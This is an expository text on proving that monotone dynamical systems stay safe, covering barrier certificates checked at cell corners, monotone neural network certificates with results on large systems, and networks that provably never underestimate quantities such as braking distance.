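If both variables start between 0 and 1, each has an exact range 0.7 wide after one step. Using those ranges as the input box for the second step gives ranges 0.49 wide, but the exact ranges are 0.31 wide, because the box contains combinations of x₁ and x₂ that the system cannot reach. Changing the variables' signs does not help. x₂ raises x₁ while x₁ lowers x₂, and flipping the sign of either variable reverses both effects, so one variable still lowers the other.

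### Proving that a system stays safe forever

Two simulations cover only the steps we run, but one more evaluation can cover all later steps. Suppose a reservoir overflows at 4 units. With the most rain, the state (4, 4) leads to (3.8, 3.6), which is lower in both coordinates. Every state at or below (4, 4) therefore leads to one at or below (3.8, 3.6), so reservoirs that start with at most 2 units never overflow. In general, if f(c, w) ≤ c for some state c and the largest w, every trajectory that starts at or below c stays at or below c.

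A barrier certificate is a more general way to prove safety. It is a function B of the state, with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, that meets these conditions:

1. B is at most γ at every starting state.
2. B is at least η at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ at the next step, whatever the outside influences are.

B starts at or below δ and never rises above it, so a trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. For the reservoirs, B can be the larger of x₁ and x₂, with γ = 2, δ = 3.9 and η = 4. If neither reservoir holds more than 3.9 units, the next state is at most (3.73, 3.51).

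This B is itself monotone. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* proves that when the unsafe set is upward closed, a monotone system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate. A set is upward closed if raising any coordinate of a state in the set gives another state in the set, as with the states that exceed a limit on density or water level.

To prove that a safe system has a monotone certificate, take the set of all states that are reachable or lie below a reachable state. Let B be low on this set and high elsewhere. B is monotone because every state below a member of the set is also a member. The set contains no unsafe state, because an unsafe state x in the set would lie below a reachable state y, and y would be unsafe too. If x lies below a reachable state y, the state after x lies below the state after y, which is also reachable, so the system never leaves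 the set.

A reservoir that must neither overflow nor run dry has two unsafe regions, and the one at low water levels is not upward closed. We can handle that region with a second certificate for −x, since changing the sign of every variable keeps the system monotone.

### Checking a certificate at the corners of cells

The proof does not tell us how to find a certificate, because it uses the set of reachable states, which we usually do not know. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* instead trains a monotone network to serve as B, using a simulator of the system. It divides the states into box-shaped cells and replaces the three conditions with checks at their corners:

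1. In each cell that contains starting states, B is at most γ at the high corner.
2. In each cell that contains unsafe states, B is at least η at the low corner.
3. In each cell where B is at most δ at the low corner, B is also at most δ one step after the high corner, with the largest outside influences.

The third check covers the whole cell. If B(x) ≤ δ for some x in the cell, B is also at most δ at the low corner, so the check applies. The state after x is no higher than the state after the high corner, so B is also at most δ at the state after x.

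For the reservoirs, one cell can contain all states from (0, 0) to (4, 4). Every other cell has a low corner with at least 4 units in one reservoir, so B is above δ there and the third check does not apply. The only simulation needed is the step from (4, 4) to (3.8, 3.6).

Large cells can make the checks fail even if the system is safe. In a two-segment road model, a state is unsafe if either density exceeds 40. One step after (40, 40), the first density is about 41.7, so a cell that ends at (40, 40) fails. The study avoids this by looking K steps ahead. B then has to stay at or below δ only if it has done so for the previous K steps, and the first K steps from the starting states need a separate check. With K = 100, four cells were enough and training took 0.05 seconds, whereas automatic splitting with K = 1 produced 103,000 cells.

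Placing the boundary better also solves this problem. Starting from (20, 20), the densities after one step are about 19.8 and 20. Since all starting densities are at most 10, this one evaluation proves that neither density ever exceeds 20.

The study's Max-Monotone Network computes

B(x) = min over j of Nⱼ(gⱼ(x)),

where each Nⱼ is a small network with one input and non-negative weights. The first feature, g₀, is the largest coordinate of x, and each of the others is the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights. The design extends the min-max networks described earlier, and it can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes on a box.

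The training loss is the sum of the squared amounts by which B fails the checks. Zero loss therefore proves that the system is safe, whereas in ordinary training it shows only that the network fits its data. If the loss stays above zero, the algorithm changes the cells or increases K and tries again. It may never succeed, in which case we learn nothing about whether the system is safe.

### Results on systems with thousands of variables

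The study certified these systems, among others:

| System | Variables | Steps ahead (K) | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Cooperating populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

With n variables, every count in the table equals n + 3K + 1. The study also proves that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n for a fixed number of cells. The unsafe regions in these tests need n cells, but checking them requires evaluating B, with no simulation.

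The two comparison methods do not use monotonicity. One searches for counterexamples to a candidate certificate, and the other uses a dense grid and limits on how fast the functions can change. With two populations, the first took 48 seconds and used 1,000 samples, the second took 86 seconds and used one million, and the monotone method took 5 seconds and used 9. With three or more populations, and on all the large systems, neither comparison method produced a certificate because it either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

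These results show how much monotonicity helps, but they don't show that the certificate has to be a neural network. In the 1,000-segment freeway, if every density is 20 and the inflow is at its largest, the next densities are 18.1 in the first segment and 20 in all the others. The starting densities are at most 5 and the limit is 40, so this single evaluation proves that the freeway stays safe forever.

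The oscillator test also requires a controller, but the safest one is obvious. It always applies the smallest input, because larger inputs never lower the state and only high states are unsafe. From the high corner of the starting box, all the phases are equal and fall together. A real controller usually has other goals, such as letting traffic through.

The tests also favour the Max-Monotone Network. Each test sets the same limit for every variable, so the largest coordinate, which the network computes as its first feature, is already close to a certificate. This may be why a plain non-negative network and a classical min-max network failed to certify the freeway or the populations within 12 hours. A learned certificate should be more useful when the starting states do not all fit under one safe corner.

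All these proofs assume that the system is monotone, which a finite number of samples can refute but not establish. According to *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025), if a monotone system starts at rest and its input never falls, its output cannot rise and then fall, so observing such a response would refute the assumption. The simulator must also match the real system, because the proof uses only the simulator's results.

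Recorded trajectories can be used when there is no simulator. If the outside influences are the same, a recorded trajectory that starts at y is an upper bound on every trajectory that starts below y. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) combines such recordings into safety certificates, and the recorded trajectories need not be safe. If the outside influences are unknown, the method adds a margin based on how sensitive the system is to changes. For the reservoirs, this margin approaches 10 units, although different rainfall can change the water level by at most about 2.9 units.

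### Combining certificates for connected systems

A system that is not monotone can still consist of monotone parts. In the example from Alavi and colleagues, x₁ lowers x₂. If we treat x₂ as a separate subsystem that receives −x₁ as its input, x₂ rises with that input. We can divide any system this way if each variable's effect on every other variable has a fixed sign.

Each subsystem i gets its own monotone function Bᵢ, which satisfies

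Bᵢ(next state) ≤ λBᵢ(current state) + qᵢ,

where λ ≥ 0 is the same for all subsystems and qᵢ is a quadratic function of the subsystem's state and input. We can think of qᵢ as an allowance for the influence of the other subsystems. One matrix condition on the connections ensures that the allowances never add up to more than zero. If the sum of the Bᵢ is at most zero, it therefore stays at most zero. As before, checks at cell corners establish the inequality for each subsystem, so nobody has to simulate the whole system.

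Alavi and colleagues applied the method to a model of gene regulation, a chain of up to 50 subsystems in which the last subsystem suppresses the first. The largest case took 3,100 samples and 15 minutes. But the theorem covers only unsafe sets in which every subsystem is in its own unsafe range at once, so the result shows only that the 50 levels never all reach 0.8 together. The example is also easy, because substances break down so fast in this model that no level starting at or below 0.2 can exceed 0.2.

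### Approximations that never underestimate

A network can also replace a calculation that is too slow or takes too much memory to run on a vehicle. Sometimes only errors in one direction are dangerous, such as underestimating braking distance. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train networks that provably never underestimate the true function f, provided f is monotone.

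They divide the inputs into cells and compute f at the high corner of each. They then train a network g with non-negative weights until its value at each cell's low corner is at least the value of f at the high corner. For any x in a cell with low corner a and high corner b,

g(x) ≥ g(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

The first step uses the monotonicity of the network, and the last uses that of the true function.

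Suppose the braking distance at v km/h is (v/10)² metres and each cell covers 10 km/h. The distance is 25 metres at 50 km/h and 36 metres at 60 km/h, so the network must return at least 36 at 50 km/h. Because the network is monotone, it also returns at least 36 at 57 km/h, where the true distance is about 32.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it therefore overestimates the distance by at least 11 metres. Halving the cell width to 5 km/h reduces this minimum to 5.25 metres, but with six inputs, halving every side multiplies the number of cells by 64. Gauffriau and colleagues also give a method that splits only the cells where f changes a lot.

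They tested the approach on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The aircraft takes a certain action only if the output is on the safe side of a threshold, so an overestimate makes it act less often but never when it is unsafe. The training data contained 150,000 grid points, while the network needs only 17,088 stored numbers. The error in the table is the root mean squared error:

| Method | Error | Test points not underestimated | Guarantee |
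|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary network, training values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone network, regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone network, adapted cells | 445.7 | not reported | Yes |

The guaranteed network's error is about 94 times that of the ordinary one, but only 2% larger than that of the network trained on raised values. Most of the excess error comes from the size of the cells. On average, the value required at a cell's low corner is 262.7 above the true value there. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the results acceptable for the application.

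*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) describes a related use of monotonicity in industrial safety analysis, where a limited number of known points gives guaranteed bounds on the result.

Gauffriau and colleagues used enforced monotonicity for formal verification in 2021, in a proof that relies on the network's non-negative weights. In 2026, Fingerhut and colleagues nevertheless wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet done this.

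### A bound on the network or on the system

A network's output range covers only the network's own outputs. If the network approximates a physical system, the system's real state can lie outside that range, as we saw with Fingerhut and colleagues' water tanks.

Under their assumptions, the methods in this section provide bounds on the system itself. Gauffriau and colleagues compare their network with values of the true function. In the work on barrier certificates, the network serves as the certificate B, not as a model of the system, and the checks use the system's responses from a simulator or recordings.

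If we know a network's largest error, we can turn a bound on its output into a bound on the system. Suppose a network predicts the reservoirs' next state with an error of at most 0.1 in each coordinate, and its prediction from (4, 4) with the most rain is (3.8, 3.6). The true next state is then at most (3.9, 3.7), so the safety proof still holds. An average error on test data is not enough, because the error may be larger at states outside the test data.

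If the network N and the true function f are both monotone, we can bound the largest error by evaluating both at the corners of cells. For any x in a cell with low corner a and high corner b,

N(a) − f(b) ≤ N(x) − f(x) ≤ N(b) − f(a).

The largest of these limits over all cells bounds the error everywhere. The bound gets tighter as the cells shrink, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues face the same problem and say their method works only for a moderate number of inputs, unless the function varies in just a few directions.
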